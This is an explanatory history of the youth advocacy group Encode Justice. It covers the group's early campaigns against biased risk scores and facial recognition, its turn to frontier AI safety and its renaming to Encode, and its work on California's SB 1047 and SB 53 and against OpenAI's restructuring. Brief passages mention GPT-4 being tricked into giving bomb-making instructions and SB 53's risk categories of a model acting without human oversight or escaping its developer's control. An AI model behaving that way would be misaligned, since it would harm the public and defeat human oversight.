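# Encode Justice's change of name to Encode and its turn toward frontier AI safety

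## What was Encode Justice before it took up frontier AI?

Encode Justice began in 2020 as a group of California high school students fighting the use of biased algorithms in the state's courts. Before 2023 it was a network of unpaid student volunteers, and nearly all of its work concerned automated systems that police, courts and schools already used. That year it began turning toward catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and by December 2024 it was calling itself Encode.

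The founder, Sneha Revanur, grew up in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the child of two software engineers. In Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2024, she said the people around her thought a computer program could fix any social problem. Like most people, she said, she assumed algorithms were objective. Then she read a news investigation of software that scores criminal defendants.

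### Risk scores and the ProPublica finding

A pretrial risk assessment tries to predict whether someone who has been arrested but not yet tried will miss a court date or be arrested again, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The software calculates a score from facts such as age and arrest history, weighting them by what past defendants with similar records went on to do. A judge can consult the score when deciding whether to hold or release the person.

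The investigation Revanur read was *Machine Bias*, published in 2016 by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. It examined COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, but Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told the reporters that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduced accuracy.

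The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Overall the score was right at about the same rate for Black and white defendants. The mistakes fell differently, and the clearest way to see this is the false positive rate: of all the people who did not reoffend, the share whom the software had wrongly rated as higher risk. The counts are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

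- Black defendants: 1,795 had no new arrest, and COMPAS had rated 805 of them medium or high risk. 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45 percent.
- White defendants: 1,488 had no new arrest, and COMPAS had rated 349 of them medium or high risk. 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23 percent.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was about twice as likely to have wrongly rated a Black defendant higher risk as a white one. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 48 percent of the white defendants low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants.

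Northpointe rejected the analysis, and the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Northpointe argued that a given score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race, as Corbett-Davies (2016) explained in the Washington Post. Of those who scored a seven, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended.

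Both sets of numbers can be right. In ProPublica's own counts, roughly four in ten of the people COMPAS rated higher risk had no new arrest, among both Black and white defendants. But COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 35 percent of white defendants, in a sample where the rearrest rates were 51 and 39 percent. As a result, Black defendants who had no new arrest were more likely than their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in each group will generally produce unequal rates of these false alarms. Arithmetic can't settle which measure of fairness to use. Revanur sided with ProPublica and called its finding "a rude awakening."

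### Proposition 25

In 2020 she learned that Californians would soon vote on bringing such tools into every pretrial court in the state. Proposition 25 was a referendum on Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown had signed two years earlier. The law replaced cash bail, the money a defendant pays to leave jail before trial, with risk assessments that would advise judges, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*. The law had not taken effect because the bail industry had gathered enough signatures to force a public vote. A no vote would strike it down and leave cash bail in place.

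Revanur, then 15, launched Encode Justice in July 2020 to win a no vote. It had 15 other teenage volunteers, most of whom Revanur knew through school, according to Metz's CNN report of September 2021, *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. Revanur later put the number at 20 or 30. They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, ran phone banks and texted voters. Some lived outside California. Mrudula Rapaka, a student in Virginia, began calling California voters after seeing Revanur's posts on Instagram, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* of June 2021.

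The measure lost 56.4 percent to 43.6 percent, or by about 2.1 million votes, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

On any reasonable reading, the students deserve very little of the credit for Proposition 25's defeat. Revanur said in *How Youth Activism is Shaking Up AI with Sneha Revanur*, a podcast interview with Drage and McInerney, that she had found "no organised pushback to the measure," but that is wrong. Human Rights Watch's statement *US* (2020) urged a no vote on July 29, the same month that Encode Justice started. The ACLU of Southern California, the NAACP and The Bail Project, a charity that helps people make bail, also opposed the measure, as KPBS's *California Sticks To Cash Bail, Rejects Nation-Leading Move* reported. So did a number of sheriffs and prosecutors, according to LAist's *Prop 25 Fails*. Revanur's narrower point, that few young people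 had joined the fight, is easier to believe. The group's website has also claimed, more modestly, that it "helped defeat" the measure in coalition with others.

The bail industry, which had the most to lose, also opposed the measure. Reports to the California Secretary of State (2020) show $10.2 million in contributions against it through mid-October, including $9.8 million to a committee that the American Bail Association sponsored. Money alone doesn't explain the result, because the yes side had raised $13.4 million by the same date.

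The civil rights groups and the bail companies wanted the same vote for opposite reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Vote Criminal Legal System Reform* (2020) called for ending money bail without adopting risk assessments, while the companies wanted to keep money bail. Money bail survived, at least for the time being.

A no vote was also not clearly better for Black defendants. In the official voter guide, California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, supporters answered the charge of bias by saying that judges would make the decisions and that the law provided for public review of the tools. Researchers at the California Policy Lab in Berkeley, cited by KPBS, predicted that the new system would raise release rates more for Black people than for other groups, but that Black people would still be seven to ten percentage points less likely than white and Latino people to be released before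 arraignment. Voters could weigh these predictions differently depending on whether they cared more about the number of people in jail or the racial gap in release rates.

The vote blocked a statewide mandate for the algorithms but did not remove those already in use. The digital rights group EFF, citing a 2019 report, pointed out that risk tools were part of the bail system in 49 of California's 58 counties.

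### From one ballot measure to a network

The students kept going after the vote. Some accounts, such as The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, date the founding of Encode Justice to this point. Accounts probably differ because the group began in July as a single-issue campaign and became a standing organization after November.

Encode Justice next targeted facial recognition, software that matches a face in a photo or video to a stored image. The software has made more mistakes with people of color, and Metz noted that police had wrongly arrested several Black men because of it. The issue was personal for some members. At a summer camp, the software had confused Damilola Awofisayo, who became the group's director of external affairs, with someone else, and her ID card showed another camper's picture.

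In 2021 members lobbied in Washington, D.C., for a national ban. That September they joined the ACLU of Massachusetts and a youth group, the Student Immigrant Movement, in a week of action for a state ban on the technology in schools. They also spoke at a public hearing in Minneapolis before the city barred its police and other departments from using the technology. Encode Justice later listed Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle among the cities where it had "contributed to" local limits on surveillance. The evidence supports little more than that, since testimony at a hearing is one of many influences on a city council.

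The volunteers spent much of the rest of their time teaching. The education director, Vidya Bharadwaj, emailed high school teachers and offered to speak to their classes over Zoom. The lessons covered subjects such as AI in policing, health care and hiring. One of Bharadwaj's examples was a pricing model that undervalues Black-owned homes. The group reported reaching more than 3,000 students by mid-2021 and more than 20,000 by 2024.

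Encode Justice's most prominent early work in Washington concerned the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released in October 2022. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* describes it as a nonbinding document with five principles. The principles cover safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

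Revanur told Drollette that she advised the office on the principles. She also said that when the project stalled in the summer of 2022, the group pressed senators to revive it, and that she wrote an op-ed on the subject with Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022) confirms the public campaigning, listing Encode Justice as an endorser and Revanur as a signer of a letter to the office's new director. The advisory role rests on her own account, though another member, the chapter director Kashyap Rajesh, mentioned a meeting with the White House office in an interview with the BU Center for Antiracist Research. Revanur said the result still needed "regulations with real teeth."

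### How the chapters worked

Encode Justice had almost no money at first. One of its early grants was $5,000 from the We Are Family Foundation. By 2023 its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In September 2021 an executive team of 15 students ran the organization, 12 of them in high school and three in college. Below them were chapters, each for a state, country or campus, which chose much of their own work. Rajesh started as head of the Illinois chapter and rose to coordinate the chapters worldwide.

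For a time, chapters worked in pairs, hosting town halls and running email and phone campaigns together. On weekends the advocacy team held phone banks to lobby officials on particular bills. The group began during the pandemic and did nearly everything over Zoom and Slack, which let students in Korea, Egypt and India take part.

Published membership figures vary mostly because they come from different years:

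- September 2021: about 250 volunteers, in more than 35 states and 25 countries
- May 2023: 600 members
- January 2024: 900 members
- Later in 2024: about 1,000 members, in more than 50 chapters

These appear to be the group's own counts, and they don't show how many members were active. In the Drollette interview, Revanur seems to place the 900 students just after the 2020 vote, but CNN's much lower number from the following year rules that out. The network was therefore at its largest in 2024, after the group had begun to change direction and shortly before it moved away from the volunteer model.

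### AI ethics and frontier AI safety

Everything described so far falls within AI ethics, whose researchers and advocates are concerned mainly with the present harms of AI, including bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Encode Justice used the term for its own workshops. Frontier AI safety is work to prevent severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with making weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems.

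Critics of COMPAS worry that courts will trust software that isn't good enough, while people in frontier AI safety worry about highly capable software that people may be unable to direct or stop. Revanur told Qureshi, who interviewed her for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2026, that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that people would overestimate AI and defer to unreliable systems. She was recalling this six years later, but it fits what she told Drage and McInerney while still in high school, which was that she expected AI to extend existing harms rather than create radically new ones.

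The evidence also differs. ProPublica could count false alarms because the defendants had already received their scores and two years had passed. The case for frontier AI safety concerns catastrophes that haven't happened, so it relies on tests of what current models can do and on extrapolation to later ones. The remedies also apply to different institutions, since a ban on facial recognition binds a police department or a school, while rules for frontier AI bind the few companies that build the models.

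A person can want both fair bail decisions and safe frontier models, but in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn politicians and the press to AI, the communities behind these two causes were competing for the same hearings, headlines and grants. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other prominent critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that were already happening. People worried about catastrophic risk could answer that if the dangers were real, waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

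Congress had little expertise in technology. Revanur complained in Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, published on May 1, 2023, that her group was "almost always speaking to a judiciary staffer or a commerce staffer" rather than to a technology specialist.

In the spring of 2023, Encode Justice was only starting to work out its position on current harms and emerging threats from AI. The Politico article covered an open letter that the group and nine other youth organizations had just sent to Congress and the White House, asking for young people to have seats on AI oversight and advisory boards. Revanur said the group had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI," and described the letter as "a marking point that we're pivoting." Encode Justice later called the choice between current harms and emerging threats a false one and blamed "AI factionalism" for it.

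## Why did it turn to frontier AI safety and drop "Justice" from its name?

Revanur now says that using ChatGPT convinced her she had badly underestimated AI. In 2023 and 2024, she and her colleagues instead said that AI had created new dangers, which the group would take on without giving up its older causes. The group started calling itself Encode in late 2024, about a year and a half after its turn toward frontier AI safety began, and seems never to have announced the name change or given a reason for it.

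### What the group said in 2023 and 2024

The May 2023 letter asking for young people on AI oversight boards already touched on frontier AI safety. The students wrote of the "urgency of acting to mitigate emerging technological threats," in a passage that Encode later put on its website. That July, Revanur joined a private White House roundtable on AI with Vice President Kamala Harris.

On October 25, 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute made a much more detailed proposal in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress. The partnership was significant because the institute had published the pause letter that Gebru, Bender and others had criticized that spring.

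The two groups wanted a federal licensing system similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Companies would need permission to deploy advanced AI systems, and the most capable models would face the strictest checks. Licensing would also cover high-risk uses of narrow AI, which is built for a particular task. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and manipulation, as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The developer would have to show that its AI was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. A new agency, modeled on the one that regulates car safety, would run the licensing system.

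This design lent some support to the groups' claim that lawmakers faced a "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes, since a single license could require tests for both. The argument is weaker for a small advocacy group, because volunteers who spend a weekend phoning legislators about bioweapons have less time to work on bias. Encode Justice promised not to abandon its "unfinished efforts to mitigate existing harms," but it didn't say how it would divide its time.

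As evidence of the new dangers, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute cited reports that people could trick GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and that AI meant for drug discovery could design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. Revanur used the same two examples in interviews over the next few months. Both are reasonable grounds for worrying about misuse, although a drug-discovery program is a specialized tool and making a weapon takes much more than designing a molecule. They provide very little evidence about loss of control, which the two groups said might happen if AI came to surpass people at most tasks.

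In January 2024 Revanur told Drollette that organizations like hers were "shifting towards making sure we can prepare for those threats," while keeping present harms in view. She thought people might lose meaningful control of AI and that the damage might be irreversible. The next month, in The Ink's *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (2024), she said many of AI's problems arose because it amplified the worst of human nature and institutions. But she also said some threats "were not within the realm of human capabilities before." This was a change from her high school view that AI would mainly extend existing harms.

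### The 2030 platform

The fullest statement of the group's position during the turn came in May 2024, when Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *AI 2030*, set out 22 recommendations for governments and companies to carry out by the end of the decade. The five authors were between 19 and 22 years old. They sorted the recommendations under five headings:

- Trust and human connection: nine recommendations, including labels on AI-generated content and limits on deepfakes
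- Rights and freedoms: four, including independent audits for bias
- The economy: three, including a global fund for retraining workers
- Autonomous weapons: two, including a treaty to ban offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control
- International cooperation: four, including a global authority to limit the spread of the most dangerous AI capabilities

Only three of the platform's 22 recommendations deal mainly with the most powerful models: the global authority, an international research institute modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and national rules that would require safety evaluations and make negligent developers liable. The count understates their importance, since a global authority that monitors large-scale computing is a far bigger request than a label on a political ad. Still, the platform showed that in 2024 the group cared about many other issues, including the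 ones it had started with.

The signatories came from both communities that had been quarreling a year earlier. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for warning about catastrophic risk, signed. So did Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, who led a large coalition of civil rights groups. Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, praised the group's "comprehensive approach," according to the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*. Encode Justice had evidently persuaded some people on each side that it meant what it said about present and future harms.

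Its lobbying that year was less evenly balanced. Encode Justice was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the largest models. In a September op-ed, *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety*, Revanur and the actor Jason George acknowledged that the governor had signed other AI bills, such as protections for performers' likenesses, but said these did not address the most serious risks. They also had better evidence by then, because OpenAI had rated its own newest frontier model a "medium" risk for helping people create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, up from "low" for the previous one.

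### Revanur's later account

In 2026, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had been "a capabilities sceptic." Friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to reason with her about more powerful AI but did little to change her mind. ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and she said that using language models every day made her feel "humbled by how wrong and how dismissive" she had been.

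She concluded that her way of thinking about the future had been at fault. To avoid being surprised again, she would have to accept more extrapolation and imagination than she was at first comfortable with. Her main fear had been that people would trust AI too much, but it became that society was underestimating how good AI would get and failing to prepare.

By her account, she already believed in 2020 that politicians were paying far too little attention to AI and that society would hand over more and more authority to it. Those beliefs apply both to a judge who defers to a bad risk score and to a government that can no longer direct a very capable system. She later revised her estimate of how capable AI would become.

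ChatGPT was good evidence that she had been wrong about capabilities, but much weaker evidence that future systems would escape human control, because a chatbot can be surprisingly good at writing essays without being dangerous. The second conclusion depends on the extrapolation she described, and people who shared her surprise at ChatGPT could still disagree about how far to extrapolate. She would presumably answer that her earlier mistake was refusing to extrapolate.

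Revanur had already told Politico in May 2023 about her group's earlier skepticism and its pivot, and the dates in her 2026 account fit, so the story of a skeptic who changed her mind wasn't invented later. She could still have tidied up the history, because she was recalling events from more than three years earlier, her career was by then built around catastrophic risk, and her interviewer took that risk seriously.

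Revanur's 2026 account is also compatible with what the group said at the time. The group had given reasons to worry about frontier AI, and Revanur later described how she came to accept them. The emphasis did change. In 2023 and 2024 the group presented catastrophic risk as an addition to its existing work, whereas in 2026 Revanur called her change of mind "the unlock of everything that I've accomplished since then." She still listed job losses and children's safety among the issues Encode wanted candidates for office to take up, but she mentioned criminal justice only as the example that had motivated her in 2020.

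### How Encode Justice became Encode

Revanur chose the original name herself and told Drollette that she had deliberately avoided anything hostile to technology. "Encode Justice" meant building justice into AI systems from the beginning rather than stopping innovation. When she gave this explanation in January 2024, she was already talking about catastrophic risk, and she said that the message "still holds true." She evidently saw no conflict then between the name and the new work.

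Encode Justice had also linked AI safety to its old name. On its website, the group wrote that people must "encode justice and safety" into technology, and it summed up its mission as "encode, not end code."

The old name lasted into the fall of 2024. Sunny Gandhi, the vice president of political affairs, was still described as "at Encode Justice" in a statement on the veto of SB 1047 that appeared on the California State Senate website on September 29. On October 20, The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024) still called Revanur the "founder and president" of Encode Justice.

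Encode (2024) was using the new name by December 4, in a press release about deepfake legislation. The group was apparently still switching, because the release's closing paragraph is headed "About Encode Justice" and uses both names. Another release on the same legislation the next day had the heading "About Encode" and didn't use the old name. On December 27, the group's lawyers used "Encode" alone in Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By March 2025, the group had registered to lobby in Washington as Encode AI Corporation.

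Encode dropped "Justice" from its name without publicly breaking with its earlier work on algorithmic justice. In early 2025 its website still listed testimony in favor of limits on facial recognition, and AI workshops for underserved young people in Chicago, as examples of what it did. The website may have been out of date, so this doesn't prove that the work was continuing. Encode doesn't appear to have explained why it dropped the word, and its reasons may have been practical, political or both.

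### What changed in the mission statements

The group's descriptions of itself are more informative than its name. The table compares the descriptions on the old website and in the December 2024 court filing with those in Encode's February 2025 statement on an AI summit in Paris and on its 2026 home page.

| Source and date | How the group described itself | Concerns it named |
|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice, around 2024 | A youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" | Algorithmic bias, misinformation, threats to democracy, job losses, loss of human control |
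| Encode, December 2024 | "A youth-led organization" with over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries | Deepfakes, children's safety online, algorithmic weapons, the possibility of "transformative AI" |
| Encode, February 2025 | "The leading global youth voice" for AI guardrails | Disinformation, global catastrophic risk, effects on workers |
| Encode, 2026 | "A small advocacy team" | Bioweapons, harm to children, loss of individual liberty, AI escaping human control |

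The group dropped the word "equitable" first, calling instead for "safe and responsible" AI in both of the early December 2024 press releases. The court filing's description of Encode's work also omitted bias, although the lawyers mentioned it later in their argument, in nearly the same words as the 2023 letter with the Future of Life Institute.

The references to young people lasted longer and were still prominent in February 2025, well after the change of name, but the 2026 home page has none. The geographic emphasis also changed. Encode Justice said it had members on every inhabited continent, whereas Encode now says it fights "to make AI work for the American people."

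Encode only partly kept its promise to continue working on existing harms. One of the eight recent wins on its 2026 home page is a federal law against deepfake pornography, which is an existing harm, but none concerns risk scores, policing or facial recognition. The list covers only recent successes, so Encode may have done work on these subjects that isn't listed, but they are clearly no longer what it wants to be known for.

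### From student volunteers to a professional staff

In the first December 2024 release, Encode claimed 1,300 young members, more than ever before. By 2026, according to its published biographies, it had a staff of ten, seven of them in Washington, D.C. The volunteer model therefore seems to have ended sometime after the name change.

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for abandoning it. The first was that building and motivating a network of unpaid high school and college students took more work than the results justified. The students could produce a burst of calls to a member of Congress, which she had found exciting, but it was hard to turn their efforts into political results.

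Her second reason was honesty. She said people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed, so she could not credibly claim to speak for all of them, and could not have done so even with the old network. *AI 2030*, which Revanur co-wrote, had said that Encode Justice, with its thousand members, "represents millions of young people across the globe." Nobody had elected it to do that, and volunteers who joined because they already cared about AI policy were unlikely to be typical of their generation.

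Encode now recruits groups that already have firm views and lets them speak for themselves. Revanur's examples included child safety organizations and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. This is more honest than claiming to represent a generation, but it doesn't entirely solve the problem, since Encode still has considerable influence over which groups it brings to a legislator's attention.

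Qureshi suggested in the interview that the group might have given up grassroots organizing at the wrong moment, now that so much of the public was angry about AI. Revanur replied that volunteer networks were very hard to build and that public opinion was too mixed for one group to speak for it. Her reply explains why she found the old model frustrating, but it doesn't show that a better-funded version, with paid organizers supporting the students, would also have failed.

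Some of the student leaders stayed on as professionals. Gandhi and Adam Billen, who were both 22 when they helped write *AI 2030*, became co-executive directors, and Revanur remained president. Encode also hired people with experience in government and policy. Seve Christian, the director of California policy, had spent seven years in the state legislature and was the lead staffer there for SB 53, the frontier AI law that followed SB 1047. Jesse Rothman, a policy advisor, had run a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice, experience about as close to the group's original subject as any on the current staff.

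Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and vice president of state affairs, came from the AI safety side of the old divide. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he has degrees in law and public policy from Stanford and previously worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calvin was at Encode by February 2025, when he represented it at the Paris summit. Brian McGrail, Encode's senior policy counsel, had also worked at the fund.

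These hires gave Encode lawyers who already specialized in frontier AI safety. The hires probably didn't start the turn, since Encode Justice was already writing to Congress about loss of control in 2023, when it was still a student network. But people tend to work on what they know, so the hires made a return to bail algorithms and school facial recognition less likely.

### Early and current funders

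The group's donors also changed. In October 2023 its website listed the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site critical of the group. At the time, the group was a project of Future Incubator, a fiscal sponsorship program that lets small groups receive donations through an established organization.

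In 2026, Encode still names America's Promise Alliance and the We Are Family Foundation among its funders. The others it names are the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, and two prominent backers of work on catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

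The two lists of funders don't show that Encode Justice changed direction for money. Neither of the two catastrophic-risk funders was on the October 2023 list, and the group published its licensing letter with the Future of Life Institute that same month, so in the public record, the change of direction came before the money. The group could still have been hoping for future grants, but funders also look for organizations that already agree with them. Without the dates and sizes of the grants, there is no way to tell how much the money influenced the group's direction.

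## How did allies, critics and AI companies respond?

Encode's old allies in AI ethics and civil liberties said almost nothing in public about its turn toward frontier AI safety. OpenAI reacted most strongly, subpoenaing the group in 2025 while it was lobbying for SB 53.

### The old allies

The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on the present harms of AI, seem to have made no public statement about Encode's turn toward frontier AI safety or its new name. CAIDP, the ACLU, EFF and Encode's former chapter leaders also seem to have said nothing publicly. They may have approved, disagreed in private or not noticed, since Encode never announced the change of name.

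EFF was still on good terms with Encode Justice when the group's turn toward frontier AI safety was well under way. In June 2024 EFF published a friendly interview with Siri M., who led the North Carolina chapter. That chapter and those in Oregon and Georgia had joined the Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups allied with EFF. In its introduction to the interview, EFF repeated Encode Justice's warning about "the loss of human control over increasingly powerful systems" without objecting.

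Allies who dealt mainly with the chapters had little to complain about, since the work Siri described was much like that of the early years. Her chapter had lobbied the council in Cary, North Carolina, to pass an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, and had gathered students' accounts of surveillance at school. It was planning campaigns on facial recognition and the surveillance of immigrant communities. She didn't mention frontier AI, although the national organization was working on SB 1047 that summer.

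### Positions on the bills

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her group did a lot of work to win over labor unions and Hollywood actors on SB 1047 and to coordinate letters of support.

SB 53 began in 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode and two other groups as sponsors and Oakland Privacy as a supporter, and records no opposition received by the deadline. The bill later grew to cover companies' safety plans, and more organizations took sides. The table shows some of the positions in September 2025, as listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

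| Position on SB 53 | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Support | CAIDP, Oakland Privacy, Center for Digital Democracy, California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Common Sense Media, Future of Life Institute, Anthropic |
| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association |
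| Not listed | EFF, ACLU, AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, OpenAI |

CAIDP's support is the most telling because it had campaigned alongside Encode Justice for the AI Bill of Rights, so at least one old ally evidently thought a bill about catastrophic risk was worth backing. The ACLU of Southern California and the NAACP had sided with the students against Proposition 25, but neither the ACLU nor the NAACP appears on either side of SB 53. Their absence doesn't make them opponents, since organizations take no position on most bills.

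The new name wasn't used consistently in Sacramento either. The September analysis calls the sponsor "Encode Justice," nine months after the group began using the shorter name. The list of supporters includes the group three times, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice.

Anthropic was the only major frontier AI company on the list of supporters. Its letter to the committee praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did, and would stop any of them from gaining an edge by cutting back on safety. By its own account, then, Anthropic would have to change little to comply.

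The three trade associations that wanted amendments worried about trade secrets and fines of up to $1 million for what might be paperwork errors. They also complained that the bill was too narrow because its strictest rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful model. Their point about DeepSeek was sound, though asking for a bill to cover more companies can also help an association that wants it to fail.

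### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often object that frontier AI safety draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Frightening stories about extinction may attract more hearings and grants than present harms do, even if the evidence for them is weaker. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues made a version of this argument against the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, but no prominent critic appears to have made it against Encode by name.

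Since the 2023 licensing letter, Encode has replied that the same rules can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. In its December 2024 court brief, it added that nobody has to believe AI could cause human extinction to want safe AI, because the public already faces algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses.

A licensing system could have worked that way, but SB 53 mostly doesn't. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

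- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53 would do nothing for the more than 1,100 defendants affected by COMPAS's false alarms in ProPublica's data. That is far more than 50 people, but COMPAS is nowhere near the computing threshold, it made its mistakes one defendant at a time, and a misleading risk score isn't on the list.

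Parts of the bill might help indirectly. For example, university researchers could use the public computing cluster to study bias in large models. But the whistleblower protections cover only catastrophic risks and violations of the bill's disclosure rules, so they would not protect an engineer who reported a racist hiring tool.

Encode was therefore right that one law could address both kinds of harm, but its best-known law deals almost entirely with one. Division of labor would be a better defense. EFF and the ACLU knew far more about surveillance than a student group did, and they were still working on it. If few organizations were lobbying on frontier AI, Encode could plausibly do more good there. But this defense is hard to reconcile with the group's promise to keep working on existing harms. It also depends on someone else taking over the local work, and a national organization may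 never get around to the council in Cary.

### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

In 2024, OpenAI's original nonprofit still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The company planned to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran a competitor, asked a federal court in California to block the change. On December 27, Encode asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, supporting only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring.

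Encode's main argument was about directors' duties. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its charitable purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, in a way that was safe and benefited humanity. The directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and they owe no legal duty to the people meant to benefit.

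OpenAI had promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for its investors could legally do that. The nonprofit's board could also cancel all the investors' equity if safety required it, and Encode said the restructuring would make this impossible.

The brief's other argument was that control over AGI was a charitable asset so valuable that the nonprofit shouldn't sell it at any price. It quoted OpenAI's warning to investors that money might not mean much after AGI. This argument is weaker because it works only if OpenAI's predictions about its own technology are right, which the argument about duties doesn't require. Still, legal control had already proved less useful than it sounds, since the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and failed.

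The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell backed the effort in a press release from Encode (2024). Hinton said that letting OpenAI break its promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to others in the field.

The court accepted the brief, but OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

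### The subpoenas

In August 2025, during the final weeks of negotiation over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home at dinnertime. Calvin told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that he was so surprised he fist-bumped the deputy. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and at least six other nonprofits, most of them critics of the restructuring.

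OpenAI later published its nine requests for documents, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post scathing about the company, transcribed them. Six were about Musk, his possible partners or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader:

- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

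Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her colleagues worried about their texts, and about conversations with legislators leaking while the bill was pending. Calvin estimated that lawyers who worked for free saved Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Encode, which had only three full-time employees at the time, refused to hand over any documents.

Calvin kept most of this quiet until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. On October 10 he told the whole story on X and accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he said he hadn't wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting.

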